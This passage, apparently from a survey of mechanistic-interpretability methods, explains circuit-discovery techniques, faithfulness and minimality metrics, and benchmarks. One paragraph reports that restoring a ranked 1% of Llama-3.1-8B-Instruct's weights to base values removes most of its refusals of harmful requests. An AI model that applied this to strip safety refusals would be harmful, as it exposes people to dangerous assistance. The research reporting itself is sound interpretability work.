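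$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\text{model}\,\|\,\text{circuit})+\lambda\sum_{u,v} m_{uv}.$$

The first term penalises departures from the model's behaviour, and the second penalises the number of edges kept. The analyst chooses $\lambda$, which sets the balance between the two. During training, the method draws the masks at random from a distribution that often gives exactly 0 or 1. After training, it rounds them to get a definite circuit.

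Because all the masks change together, training can account for cases where dropping two edges would do more damage than dropping either one alone. But the size penalty still favours keeping only one of two redundant edges, so a circuit can score well without including the backups. Edge Pruning scales well. Bhaskar and colleagues applied it to CodeLlama-13B, a model about 100 times the size of GPT-2 small.

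Its main drawbacks are that $\lambda$ needs careful tuning and training can be unstable. Each run also gives a circuit of only one size, so comparing sizes means training again for each one. *Matryoshka Attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) tested a version of Edge Pruning that selects components instead of edges. Running it over a range of sizes took about 50 times as much compute as the paper's own method, which learns all the sizes in one run.

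Matryoshka Attribution gives each component a score $s_i$, starting at zero, and repeats four steps:

1. Draw a random budget $k$, the number of components to keep.
2. Convert the scores into masks that add up to $k$.
3. Run the model with each component's activation blended with its contrast value according to its mask.
4. Adjust the scores by gradient descent to improve the target, such as the logit difference.

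The masks come from

$$\alpha_i=\sigma(s_i+c_k),\qquad \sum_i\alpha_i=k,$$

where $c_k$ is whatever constant makes the sum correct. Take three components with scores 2, 0 and −2. A budget of 1 gives them masks of about 0.71, 0.25 and 0.04, and a budget of 2 gives about 0.96, 0.75 and 0.29. Every mask rises with the budget, but the order stays the same. One training run therefore produces a ranking from which the analyst can cut a circuit of any size, and each circuit contains all the smaller ones, like a set of Russian dolls. No separate penalty for size is necessary.

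After one step of plain gradient descent, the method's expected scores match a version of integrated gradients, a gradient attribution method. Further training can improve on these scores because each new gradient reflects how the other components are currently masked. Arora and colleagues report that the method beat every baseline they tuned on a standard benchmark for finding circuits, whether it selected components or edges. However, training to maximise the logit difference can produce a circuit that performs the task more strongly than the model does.

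The target can be a property of a whole answer rather than a particular token. In another experiment, Arora and colleagues looked for the weight changes that make Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct refuse harmful requests, comparing it with the base model from which Meta had trained it. A second model rated whole answers by how much help they gave, and reinforcement learning used those ratings to update the scores used to rank the weights. Restoring the top-ranked 1% of weights to their base-model values raised the result on StrongREJECT, a test of compliance with harmful requests, from 2.6 to 84.0. Accuracy on school mathematics problems fell only from 81.0% to 79.5%. This shows that changing those weights is enough to remove most refusals, although another selection might work as well.

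### JuntaLearner scores heads in sets

Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026), in *Slaying the Hydra*, address the backup problem directly. Their method, JuntaLearner, patches whole sets of heads and can hold other heads fixed while it does so. Let $M$ be the set to patch, and let $W$ be some heads downstream of it, which the authors call witnesses. The effect is

$$E(M;W)=Y(\text{clean run})-Y(M\text{ from contrast run},\ W\text{ from clean run}),$$

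where $Y$ is the target. Holding a backup in $W$ stops it from compensating, as in the last row of the earlier table. The analyst usually does not know which heads are backups, so the full measure averages over many choices of $W$. If the backup is in $W$ half the time, the primary's average effect is $(3+0.5)/2=1.75$ instead of 0.5.

Vaidyanathan and colleagues tested this correction on the indirect-object circuit. Scored alone, the backup name movers had an effect of 0.74 and the primary name movers 0.14. A perfect backup would score zero on its own, but several of these heads already help a little while the primary name movers are working. The correction reversed the order, giving the primary name movers 1.16 and the backups 0.60.

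Scoring sets helps even without holding anything fixed. Suppose the invented primary and backup are in a pool with two heads that do nothing. There are six possible pairs. Patching the primary and the backup together has an effect of 3, patching the primary with an inactive head has an effect of 0.5, and the other pairs have no effect. One way to score a head is to take the average effect of the pairs that contain it and subtract the average of those that do not:

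| Head | Pairs with it | Pairs without it | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Primary | 1.33 | 0 | 1.33 |
| Backup | 1.00 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| Either inactive head | 0.17 | 1.17 | −1.00 |

The backup now ranks above the inactive heads, whereas patching it alone would give it the same score as them. Only the order of the scores matters, so the negative scores do not mean that the inactive heads are harmful.

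Scoring every possible set is out of the question, because 144 heads have $2^{144}$ subsets. JuntaLearner instead learns which sets are worth testing:

1. Give every head a score of zero.
2. Add random noise to the scores and select the $k$ highest heads. Draw several sets this way.
3. Choose downstream heads to hold fixed, if the settings call for any.
4. Patch each set and measure how much of the behaviour disappears.
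5. Adjust the scores so that sets with larger effects become more likely, and draw again.
6. Reduce $k$ in stages. On GPT-2 small, the usual sizes are 20, 10, 6, 3 and 1.

The large sets reveal heads that matter only in combination, and the small ones help separate the important heads from the rest. Selecting the top heads is an all-or-nothing choice with no useful gradient, so the method uses a smooth approximation when it updates the scores. It then produces the final ranking by adding up the gradients recorded during training, with a limit on how much any single step can contribute.

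Vaidyanathan and colleagues compared JuntaLearner with other methods on five tasks in each of three models: GPT-2 small, Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.1-8B. They measured how much of the behaviour disappeared when they patched the top-ranked heads, with extra weight on small circuits. JuntaLearner averaged 0.65, Matryoshka Attribution 0.55 and the better version of EAP-IG 0.51. They also measured how well the circuit preserved the behaviour when they patched all the other heads, and the averages were 0.59, 0.58 and 0.48, in the same order.

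The first two methods differ in what they optimise. JuntaLearner patches the circuit itself and searches for the greatest damage, which suits an analyst who wants to disable a behaviour. Matryoshka Attribution patches everything else and searches for the best remaining performance, which suits an analyst who wants a small circuit that can perform the behaviour. The two methods can find different circuits when the model has backup components.

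Exact patching of single heads did almost as well as JuntaLearner, scoring 0.64 and 0.59 on the two measures. The researchers chose JuntaLearner's settings for each model by its typical score on these same five tasks, so its small lead is weak evidence that it is the better method.

Vaidyanathan and colleagues also found that holding all the eligible downstream heads fixed lowered the scores on GPT-2 small and Llama. On Qwen3, it made the circuits more specific to their task but worse on the other two measures. The reversal in the indirect-object circuit shows that this correction can work where researchers already know the backup heads. But the default settings for all three models hold nothing fixed, so the method's average results do not depend on the correction. They depend more on training with progressively smaller sets of heads, which improved every measure compared with using single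 heads throughout.

### Reusing a search and training simpler models

All these methods start again for each behaviour. Khadka's MechRL instead trains one network to carry out the search. For each behaviour, EAP-IG first keeps only the 3,000 highest-scoring edges in GPT-2 small. The network then removes edges in batches, or all the remaining edges from one component, until it ends the search. Its reward rises as the circuit gets smaller and falls sharply if the circuit's output diverges too far from the full model's.

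Khadka trained the network on twelve behaviours, then applied it to seven others without further training. It recovered all seven heads that earlier work had named for choosing gendered pronouns, and 11 of 12 for subject–verb agreement. The circuits were fairly large. The one for a simple logic task had 1,175 edges, which a short round of extra training reduced to 290. Khadka acknowledges that a separate search for each behaviour finds smaller circuits and takes less computation. The network also can't recover an edge that EAP-IG has left out of the initial 3,000, and so far it has only worked on GPT-2 small.

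Another option is to train a new model with simpler circuits. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained small transformers in which most weights are zero, so each part connects to only a few others. On a set of simple coding tasks, the sparse models' circuits were about 16 times smaller than those of ordinary models that predicted text equally well. Sparse models need far more computation to reach the same ability, so they are currently a way to study circuits under favourable conditions, and training them does not simplify a model already in use.

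### Which method to use at which size

The choice depends on the number of parts and the cost of each run. These are reasonable starting points:

| Model | Ranking heads | Finding edges |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small (0.1 billion parameters) | Patch every head | ACDC, or EAP-IG with exact patching of the best edges |
| 1–2 billion | Patch every head | EAP-IG or Matryoshka Attribution |
| About 8 billion | JuntaLearner or Matryoshka Attribution | Matryoshka Attribution or EAP-IG |
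| 13 billion and above | EAP-IG, then exact patching of the best heads | EAP-IG or Edge Pruning |

On the two smaller models in their study, Vaidyanathan and colleagues could patch every head in seconds to minutes, and JuntaLearner was two to eight times slower, so there is little reason to accept an approximation at that size. On Llama-3.1-8B, exact patching took 97 minutes on the slowest task, compared with 14 to 16 minutes for JuntaLearner. JuntaLearner's advantage grows with model size because exact patching needs a run for every head on every pair of prompts, while JuntaLearner's number of runs depends only on the training settings.

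The choice of method at 8 billion parameters also depends on the goal. JuntaLearner suits finding which heads the behaviour depends on, while Matryoshka Attribution suits finding a small circuit that still performs the task. Matryoshka Attribution is also the safer choice when MLP neurons or edges matter, because JuntaLearner's main tests covered only attention heads.

The last row is the least certain because neither JuntaLearner nor Matryoshka Attribution was tested on models above 8 billion parameters. EAP-IG remains practical because it needs only a few passes per pair of prompts, but its scores are best treated as a shortlist. At any model size, the analyst should patch the leading heads together as well as separately. If the joint effect is much larger than the sum of the individual effects, the group probably includes a backup head. If removing the whole group leaves the behaviour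 mostly intact, the backup is probably outside the group, and a second search with the group ablated may find it, as it did for Wang and colleagues.

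## Testing whether a circuit explains the behaviour

The search methods return a circuit for almost any prompts and target, even if the model has no compact mechanism for the task. The analyst therefore has to test the circuit on prompts that the search did not use.

The usual test leaves the circuit intact and ablates the rest of the model. If the circuit produces the behaviour, the model should still score "Mary" above "John" by about the same margin as before. Faithfulness is how closely the circuit, tested this way, reproduces the full model's behaviour.

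### The faithfulness score

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, define faithfulness as

$$f(C)=\frac{m(C)-m(\varnothing)}{m(N)-m(\varnothing)}.$$

Here $m$ is the chosen metric, usually the mean logit difference, $C$ is the circuit, $N$ is the full model, and $\varnothing$ is the empty circuit (the model with every component ablated).

Suppose the logit difference is 2.6 for the circuit, 3.0 for the full model and −1.0 for the empty circuit. The last figure can be negative because the replacement activations come from contrast prompts, where the other name is right. The score is then

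$$\frac{2.6-(-1.0)}{3.0-(-1.0)}=\frac{3.6}{4.0}=0.9.$$

A score of 0 means the circuit does no better than ablating everything, and 1 means it matches the full model. A circuit can score above 1, for example if it leaves out the negative name movers.

An average of 0.9 can hide a circuit that fails on many prompts:

| Prompt | Full model | Circuit | Empty circuit | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
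| First | 3.0 | 5.4 | −1.0 | 1.6 |
| Second | 3.0 | −0.2 | −1.0 | 0.2 |
| Average | 3.0 | 2.6 | −1.0 | 0.9 |

This circuit exaggerates the preference on one prompt and chooses the wrong name on the other, but its average is the same as before.

The indirect-object circuit has a milder form of this problem. Wang and colleagues used a simpler score, the circuit's mean logit difference as a percentage of the full model's, and got 87%. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, calculated the score for individual sentences. The middle half of the scores spanned up to 50 percentage points, and a few sentences scored tens of thousands of per cent. Scores can be this extreme when the full model's logit difference is close to zero, because the formula divides by it.

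A circuit's score also depends on whether averaging comes before or after division. Suppose the full model's logit differences on two sentences are 1 and 5, and the circuit's are 2 and 4. Each pair averages 3, so dividing the averages gives 100%. Dividing first gives 200% and 80%, which average 140%. Miller and colleagues found that dividing first raised the indirect-object circuit's score substantially.

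### Necessity, specificity and minimality

A circuit can be faithful even though the model does not depend on it. To measure necessity, the analyst ablates the circuit and leaves the rest of the model running. Vaidyanathan and colleagues divide the resulting loss by the loss from ablating everything:

$$\text{necessity}(C)=\frac{m(N)-m(N\setminus C)}{m(N)-m(\varnothing)},$$

where $N\setminus C$ is the model with only the circuit ablated. If ablating the circuit in the first example lowers the logit difference from 3.0 to 1.0, its necessity is $2/4=0.5$. The circuit can produce 90% of the behaviour by itself, but the model keeps half of the behaviour without it. Backup heads are a likely explanation.

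High necessity can be misleading too, because ablating a part that every task relies on will destroy the chosen behaviour along with the others. Vaidyanathan and colleagues therefore measure task specificity, which is the circuit's necessity for its own task minus its average necessity for other tasks. They cap the first number at 1 and count any improvement on another task as zero. If a circuit's necessity is 0.8 for its own task and 0.5, 0.1 and −0.2 for three others, its specificity is

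$$0.8-\frac{0.5+0.1+0}{3}=0.6.$$

On Qwen3-1.7B, one version of EAP-IG matched the strongest methods on necessity for four of five tasks, but its specificity was negative for three, meaning that ablating those circuits hurt performance on the other tasks more, on average, than on the intended one. The top-ranked heads overlapped considerably between tasks, so the method was partly finding heads that the model uses across tasks. An analyst who wants to switch off one behaviour should check specificity before relying on a necessity score.

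A minimal circuit contains nothing unnecessary. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) distinguishes four grades of minimality. If five components add 3, 2, −2, 1 and −1 to the logit difference, and faithfulness requires matching the full model's total, then a faithful circuit's contributions must add up to 3.

| Grade | Requirement | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | At least one part is indispensable | 3, 2, −2, 1, −1 |
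| Locally minimal | Removing any single part breaks the circuit | 3, 2, −2 |
| Subset-minimal | Removing any part or group of parts breaks it | 2, 1 |
| Cardinally minimal | No faithful circuit has fewer parts | 3 |

The second example shows why removing parts one at a time is not enough. Removing either 2 or −2 changes the total, but removing both leaves it at 3.

A single pass that tries to remove each part in turn, as ACDC does with edges, guarantees only the weakest grade of minimality. Repeating the pass until no single part can be removed gives a locally minimal circuit. Hadad and colleagues prove that one pass gives a subset-minimal circuit if adding parts never makes a faithful circuit unfaithful. That condition can fail in language models, because adding a negative name mover head to a circuit lowers its logit difference.

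### Published circuits under formal tests

Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, turned similar criteria into three statistical tests:

- **Equivalence.** The circuit should score higher than the full model about as often as it scores lower.
- **Independence.** Once the circuit is gone, the remaining model's score on a prompt should be statistically independent of the full model's score.
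- **Minimality.** Each edge should matter more than an irrelevant one. To find out how much an irrelevant edge matters, the researchers add random paths to the circuit and measure the effect of removing one of the new edges.

They applied the tests to two circuits in tiny models compiled from known programs and four that researchers had found in trained transformers.

| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
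|---|---|---|---|
| Both compiled models | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Python documentation | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Indirect objects | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Greater-than | Fail | Fail | Fail |

A circuit can fail the equivalence test and still match the model closely, because the test counts how often the circuit scores higher or lower than the model and ignores the size of the difference. A circuit that scores 0.01 below the model on every prompt fails. Shi and colleagues also compared the circuits they tested with random ones and concluded that the tested circuits were far from random. The minimality failures are more informative because they point to parts that the analyst could drop. Removing 20% of the edges from two of the circuits made little difference to how well they approximated the model.

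A pass is weaker evidence than a failure. Each test assumes that the circuit is ideal, or that the edge matters, and rejects that assumption only if there is clear evidence against it. A circuit can therefore pass because it was tested on too few prompts to detect a problem.

### How the choice of ablation changes the score

The analyst also has to choose among many reasonable ways to ablate the rest of the model. Miller and colleagues compared seven earlier studies and found that no two had used the same combination of choices. They then varied the test on which the indirect-object circuit had scored 87%.

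| Change to the test | Effect on the score |
|---|---|
| Ablate edges instead of whole components | Higher |
| Use activations from another prompt instead of averages | Lower, though the difference was statistically significant only when ablating components |
| Ablate circuit components at every token position outside their specified ones | The original setting |
| Ignore token positions and treat each component as wholly inside or outside the circuit | Lower |
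| Calculate the averages from more sentences | Higher |
| Use only sentences where the repeated name comes first | Higher |

For comparison, the table includes one setting from the original test, in which Wang and colleagues kept each head only at the token positions where their circuit uses it. They also described the circuit as a set of edges, so ablating edges at those positions fits their claim best, but it gave a median score well above 100%. Miller and colleagues suggest that a different test might have led Wang and colleagues to a different circuit.

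One of the compiled models shows why no single ablation is correct. At each position in a text, it calculates the proportion of characters so far that are "x". One of its heads needs each token's position, which is the same in every prompt. Replacing the head's input with its value from another prompt leaves this information intact, so the edge that carries it seems unnecessary, but replacing the input with zeros destroys it and makes the edge seem essential.

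This explains why replacing activations with zeros worked so much better than replacing them with contrast activations on the two compiled models Conmy and colleagues tested. Their reference circuits contained the edges that matter under zeros. When Miller and colleagues instead used the edges that matter under contrast activations as the reference, all three search methods they tested recovered the circuits perfectly.

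The choice of ablation affects what a circuit has to include, so it is part of the claim that the circuit explains the behaviour. In the Mary and John task, an analyst who wants the circuit to include whatever makes the model output a name at all can set activations outside the circuit to zero. If the aim is only to explain how the model chooses between the two names, the analyst can instead replace those activations with their averages over similar sentences.

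### The MIB benchmark

MIB makes methods comparable by fixing the prompts, the contrast prompts and the replacement rule. Its four tasks are identifying indirect objects, two-digit arithmetic, multiple-choice questions about the colour of an object, and school science questions. Mueller and colleagues included the last two because interpretability researchers had hardly studied them, so a method is less likely to do well just because its designers tuned it on familiar examples. The models are GPT-2 small, Qwen-2.5 0.5B, Gemma-2 2B and Llama-3.1-8B, and each is tested only on tasks it can do reasonably well. A private test set contains names and objects that do not appear in the public data.

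A method submits a ranking of edges or components, from which the benchmark cuts circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1% of the model to all of it. Plotting faithfulness against size gives a curve $f(C_k)$, where $k$ is the proportion of edges in the circuit. Two measures summarise it:

$$\text{CPR}=\int_0^1 f(C_k)\,dk,\qquad \text{CMD}=\int_0^1 |1-f(C_k)|\,dk.$$

CPR, the integrated circuit performance ratio, is the area under the curve, and higher is better. CMD, the integrated circuit–model distance, is the area between the curve and 1, and lower is better. Suppose a method's circuits score 1.5 over half the range of sizes and 0.5 over the other half. Its CPR is 1.0, the same as for circuits that match the model at every size, but its CMD is 0.5 instead of 0. CPR suits a search for parts that help the model do the task, while CMD suits an explanation of everything the model does, including the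 parts that make the right answer less likely.

At the benchmark's launch, EAP-IG had the best average on both measures. Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, give these CMD scores for Llama-3.1-8B on the private test set:

| Method | Indirect objects | Arithmetic | Multiple choice | Science, easy | Science, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
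| EAP | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.18 |
| EAP-IG | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.14 | 0.11 | 0.22 |

Both methods are nearly perfect on the two most-studied tasks and clearly worse on the others. Success at identifying indirect objects is therefore weak evidence of how well a method will do on a less-studied task.

The shared task was a competition based on MIB, and its circuit-finding track drew eight methods from three teams. One team averaged the edge scores of four existing methods, which raised CPR on the indirect-object task with GPT-2 small to 2.43, compared with 1.85 for EAP-IG. Another team discarded edges that helped the behaviour in some samples of the training data and hurt it in others. This method's CMD roughly matched EAP-IG's on most tasks but was much worse, at 0.45, on multiple choice with Llama-3.1-8B.

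Arora and colleagues report that by September 2026, Matryoshka Attribution led the official ranking with an average CPR of 5.6, compared with 1.95 for the runner-up. A score of 5.6 means that, averaged over circuit sizes, the circuits favoured the right answer several times more strongly than the model does, so they imitate it poorly.

Vaidyanathan and colleagues compared the two methods' CMD on MIB's public test data, using circuits of whole components. Their totals over twelve combinations of model and task give an average CMD of about 0.24 for JuntaLearner and 0.92 for Matryoshka Attribution. But Matryoshka Attribution did better when they capped faithfulness at 1 and gave small circuits more weight. It appears to rank helpful components near the top, then overshoot a faithfulness of 1 as the circuit grows.

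Another problem is that both measures give equal weight to every percentage point of circuit size, so circuits that contain more than half the model receive half the weight. Arora and colleagues point out that even a random ranking gets a CPR of about 0.25 in that range, because the circuit eventually includes everything. An analyst who wants a small circuit should look at the left end of the curve before the summary score.

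### When the worse circuit scores higher

Using the same ablation for every circuit makes their scores comparable, but a better circuit may still get a worse score. The parts inside a circuit keep computing during the test, and some of their inputs now come from another prompt. A circuit could score well because it works well on these unusual inputs rather than because it captures what the model normally does. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (Geng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) calls this change of conditions context distortion.

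They looked for cases where it might mislead an analyst. The main experiment used four tasks with published circuits: indirect objects, greater-than, Python documentation and acronyms. The researchers ran four search methods up to 30 times per task and cut every result to the size of the published circuit, so that no circuit could win by being larger. They then compared pairs of circuits from the same method on two measures:

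- **KL faithfulness**, which is how closely the circuit's output probabilities match the full model's on 100 validation prompts.
- **Held-out behaviour**, which is how often the circuit gives the full model's answer on 100 other prompts. For greater-than, it is how often the circuit gives a valid year.

The table shows how often the circuit with the better KL faithfulness had the worse held-out behaviour. The figures in brackets are the average difference in held-out behaviour for those pairs, in percentage points. Edge-SP, like Edge Pruning, learns which edges to keep.

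| Search method | Replacements from other prompts | Replacements with zeros |
|---|---|---|
| EAP | 15.9% (1.8) | 44.1% (4.1) |
| EAP-IG | 24.4% (1.1) | 37.6% (1.4) |
| ACDC | 20.6% (0.9) | 39.9% (1.4) |
| Edge-SP | 13.2% (2.0) | 42.9% (11.8) |

When the replacement values come from other prompts, most of these errors are small. One percentage point is one prompt in a hundred, so chance differences between the two sets of prompts could explain some of the reversals. The two measures can also legitimately disagree, because a small shift in probability can change the top answer while a larger shift elsewhere does not. When the replacement values are zeros, the errors are more frequent and can be large, which is another reason not to use zeros by default for language models.

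Changing the metric did not reduce the error rate much. Across the four methods, the error rate with replacements from other prompts was 18.0% for KL divergence, 16.4% for the logit difference and 17.6% for the probability difference. In some pairs the worse circuit scored better on all three metrics, so agreement between them does not guarantee a correct ranking.

To test whether context distortion was responsible, Geng and colleagues selected 100 pairs in which the error appeared on both sets of prompts, including some from compiled-style models with known circuits. They left the circuits unchanged but restored some of the signals outside them to their values in the intact model. For each pair, they tried up to 50 random selections of signals and counted a success only if the same selection corrected the ranking on both sets. They succeeded in 96 of the 100 pairs. In 60 pairs, restoring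 about 5% of the available groups of connections was enough.

This is good evidence that the replaced signals contributed to these errors. It doesn't show that those signals explain all errors, because the researchers chose persistent cases and had many attempts at each. Restored signals can also give a circuit information it could not have computed itself, so the procedure is useful for diagnosing errors, not for providing a better score.

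Held-out behaviour, the measure of which circuit is "better", depends on the same kind of intervention as the score it is supposed to check, because the researchers again replace everything outside the circuit with activations from other prompts. It also measures only answers, and Geng and colleagues acknowledge that a circuit can reproduce the model's answers without using the model's mechanism. Their results show that two reasonable tests often disagree about which circuit to keep, but they don't show which circuit is closer to the model's mechanism.

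### Circuits with provable guarantees

All these tests use a sample of prompts and replacement values, and a circuit that passes may fail on the next one. Hadad and colleagues instead prove that a circuit stays close to the full network over a continuous range. They offer two guarantees:

- **Input robustness** covers every input within a small distance of the chosen examples. For all of them, the circuit's output differs from the network's by no more than a set tolerance.
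- **Patching robustness** covers the replacement values. The circuit stays within the tolerance whichever activations the rest of the network supplies, as long as some input in the chosen range could produce them.

Proving input robustness starts with connecting a copy of the circuit to the full network so that both receive the same input. A verifier, a program that calculates guaranteed limits on a network's output, then checks whether the two outputs can ever differ by more than the tolerance. The search removes a part only if the verifier can still certify the circuit without it.

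The experiments used small image classifiers. An ordinary sampling-based search found circuits that were robust to small changes in the input only 46.5% of the time on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, and 9.5% of the time on TaxiNet, another image dataset. Every circuit from the verified search was robust, as the method requires, and these circuits were only slightly larger. But the verified search took about 50 minutes per circuit on CIFAR-10, and about 90 minutes for patching robustness, while sampling took a quarter of a second.

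Patching robustness partly answers the objection that a score depends on one arbitrary replacement value, because it covers a range of them. But the analyst still chooses the range and the tolerance, and the proof does not cover inputs outside that range. The circuits in these experiments had about 5 to 66 neurons or image filters, whereas GPT-2 small has more than 32,000 edges. Hadad and colleagues acknowledge that current verifiers cannot handle state-of-the-art models. It is also unclear what range would suit text, where changing a single word can alter the input considerably.

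### A checklist for a claimed circuit

1. **State the claim.** Record the prompts, the metric, the units of the circuit and the replacement rule. Test a circuit of edges by ablating edges, and a circuit tied to token positions at those positions.
2. **Measure faithfulness on new prompts.** Report the spread as well as the average, and how often the circuit gives the same answer as the model.
3. **Compare it with alternatives of the same size.** Include random circuits and the result of at least one other search method. Treat small differences in score as ties.
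4. **Ablate the circuit.** If much of the behaviour survives, search the remaining model for backups.
5. **Ablate it on other tasks.** If they suffer as much as the target task, the circuit probably contains general-purpose parts.
6. **Remove parts singly and in groups.** Pairs that cancel each other out will look essential if the analyst only removes one at a time.
7. **Change the ablation.** Repeat the main tests with a second replacement rule and a second kind of contrast prompt. If the verdict changes, limit the claim to the conditions under which it holds.
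8. **Predict something new.** Use the proposed mechanism to predict an error or the effect of a specific intervention, as Wang and colleagues did with sentences that repeat both names. A circuit can match the model's outputs for the wrong reasons, so a successful prediction adds evidence that a faithfulness score cannot provide.

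## Checking whether one behaviour has several mechanisms

A circuit can pass all these tests and still combine several mechanisms. Search methods such as EAP-IG score every edge on every prompt, average the scores over the dataset and build one circuit from the averages. This works if the model processes every prompt in the same way, but if it uses different mechanisms for different prompts, averaging hides that.

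Suppose a model answers 50 of 100 prompts through edge A, 45 through edge B and 5 through edge C. Each edge scores 2 on its own prompts and 0 on the rest, so the averages are 1.0, 0.9 and 0.1. A search that keeps the two edges with the highest averages returns A and B as if they worked together. It drops C, although five prompts depend on it entirely. An edge that helps on half the prompts and does equal harm on the other half averages zero, so the search drops it too.

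### Two tasks in one circuit

Rai and colleagues tested this by mixing prompts from different tasks. One task was addition, such as "10 + 50 =", and another was entity binding, keeping track of what belongs with what, as in "The pen is in box A and the cup is in box B. Box A contains the". They used EAP-IG to find circuits in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, kept the top 5% of edges each time, and measured faithfulness on both tasks.

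| Prompts used for the search | Faithfulness on arithmetic | Faithfulness on entity binding |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Entity binding | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The circuit for each task fails on the other task, so the model probably uses different mechanisms for them. Yet the mixed prompts produce a single circuit that handles both, and its faithfulness doesn't reveal the mixture. Only its edges do: 28% are in both single-task circuits, 15% only in the arithmetic circuit, 55% only in the entity-binding circuit and 2% in neither. The researchers saw the same pattern in GPT-2 small and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and with two other ways of scoring edges.

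All three circuits are the same size, so the mixed circuit contains only 43% of the arithmetic circuit's edges. It still does arithmetic just as well, which means the model can do without more than half of the arithmetic circuit's edges or replace them with others. A circuit's list of edges is therefore a poor guide to its mechanism.

### Variants of the same task

Nobody would mix arithmetic with boxes by accident, but prompts for a single task can also differ in ways that matter to the model. Rai and colleagues wrote 32 variants of four tasks, changing the complexity, the sentence structure or the subject matter. For example, an indirect-object prompt could have three people instead of two, or single letters in place of names. They found a circuit for each variant and tested it on another variant of the same task. The shortfall when a circuit from variant $i$ runs on variant $j$ is

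$$\Delta_{i\to j}=f(C_j,D_j)-f(C_i,D_j),$$

where $f$ is faithfulness, $C_i$ is the circuit found on variant $i$ and $D_j$ is the test set for variant $j$. A circuit fails to transfer if the shortfall is larger than chance differences between test prompts would explain.

| Task | Both directions transfer | One direction | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect objects | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Entity binding | 28 | 70 | 3 |
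| Arithmetic | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Sequence completion | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 43 | 86 | 7 |

The seven pairs in the last column are the best evidence that one task can involve more than one mechanism. The 86 one-way pairs are harder to interpret, because one mechanism may include the other. On Llama, for example, a circuit found mostly on sums of three numbers also worked for sums of two, but not the other way round. Adding three numbers may use the whole mechanism for adding two, plus an extra step.

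The totals also depend heavily on entity binding, which accounts for 101 of the 136 pairs. Many of those pairs differ only in which item the prompt asks about. On Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the circuit for questions about the first item had a faithfulness of 0.93 on those questions and 0.27 on questions about the eighth item. Someone who studied only sequence completion would have concluded that every variant shares a mechanism.

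### Grouping the prompts before the search

Testing variants only works if the analyst can guess which differences matter. Data-driven circuit discovery, the remedy that Rai and colleagues propose, instead groups the prompts by how the model appears to process them. Their implementation has five steps:

1. Score every edge on every prompt with EAP-IG, but don't average the scores.
2. For each prompt, mark the smallest set of edges that accounts for 99% of the total score, ignoring signs. Each prompt is now a list of ones and zeros, with about 10,000 entries for GPT-2 small and a million for Llama-3.1-8B.
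3. Compress each list to 20 numbers with principal component analysis, which keeps the directions in which the prompts differ most.
4. Group prompts with similar numbers, using k-means clustering.
5. Run an ordinary circuit search on each group.

The analyst no longer has to group the prompts in advance, but still provides the dataset, the contrast prompts and the metric, so the method remains target-conditioned.

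In all three mixed datasets, every group it formed contained prompts from only one task. On GPT-2 small, the circuits found on indirect-object prompts were close to useless for sequence completion, and vice versa. When the researchers split the same data at random, the resulting circuits worked about equally well on both tasks.

The number of groups is less informative, because several groups can share one mechanism. The GPT-2 small dataset had three variants of each task, and the method found four groups of indirect-object prompts and three of sequence-completion prompts. But the groups did not match the variants, and the circuits for the three sequence-completion variants all transfer to one another.

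Within a single task, the method mostly separated the two variants in the seven pairs where neither circuit transferred. It placed all the indirect-object prompts and 87–99% of the entity-binding prompts in a group dominated by one variant, compared with 50% by chance. In four of the seven pairs, the resulting circuits clearly worked on different variants, and a fifth pair showed a weaker version of this pattern. Random splits produced the pattern in two pairs. For the other 129 pairs, the method's groups were not consistently better than random ones.

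In these tests, the researchers also set the number of groups to the known number of variants, because the standard way of choosing it produced too many groups within a single task. An analyst with a new dataset would not know that number. Rai and colleagues treat the groups as hypotheses to test, and the results don't support a stronger claim.

### Different circuits for the same computation

Bayat Makou and colleagues had the opposite concern, that a search might return different circuits even when the mechanism is the same. They used a copying task that hardly depends on meaning. The prompt contains five random words, a target word, ten more random words and then the first five again, and the model should continue with the target. They varied only how common the words were in the models' training text.

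The researchers ran ACDC on five models from the open Pythia family, ranging from 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. They tested each model on four bands of word frequency and a control condition that sampled words at their natural frequencies. Three searches per condition on each model gave 75 circuits.

The models at first seemed to use partly different circuits for rare and common words. The usual measure of overlap is the Jaccard index, which divides the number of edges two circuits share by the number in either. In every model, circuits from the same frequency band overlapped slightly more than circuits from different bands. The proportion of edges found in all five conditions fell from 74% in the smallest model to 27% in the largest.

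The researchers then tested whether the edges found in only one band help only with that band. They started from the core, the edges found in all five conditions, and added one band's own edges. These edges helped almost as much with the other bands, so edges that seemed specific to rare words also helped with common ones. In Pythia-1.4B, adding them raised accuracy by 75.6 percentage points on the same band and by 73.3 points on the others, a transfer efficiency (the second gain divided by the first) of 97%. The other models ranged from 81% to 96%.

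Other combinations of edges also work. In the four larger models, the edges found in at least three conditions recovered at least 99% of the accuracy that the core lacked, without any of the band-specific edges. Most band-specific edges were also artefacts of a particular search, since 87–93% of them appeared in only one of three repeats. Bayat Makou and colleagues call this phantom specialization, meaning that the circuits differ in structure but not reliably in what they compute. Subject–verb agreement gave similar results, with transfer efficiencies of 94–99%.

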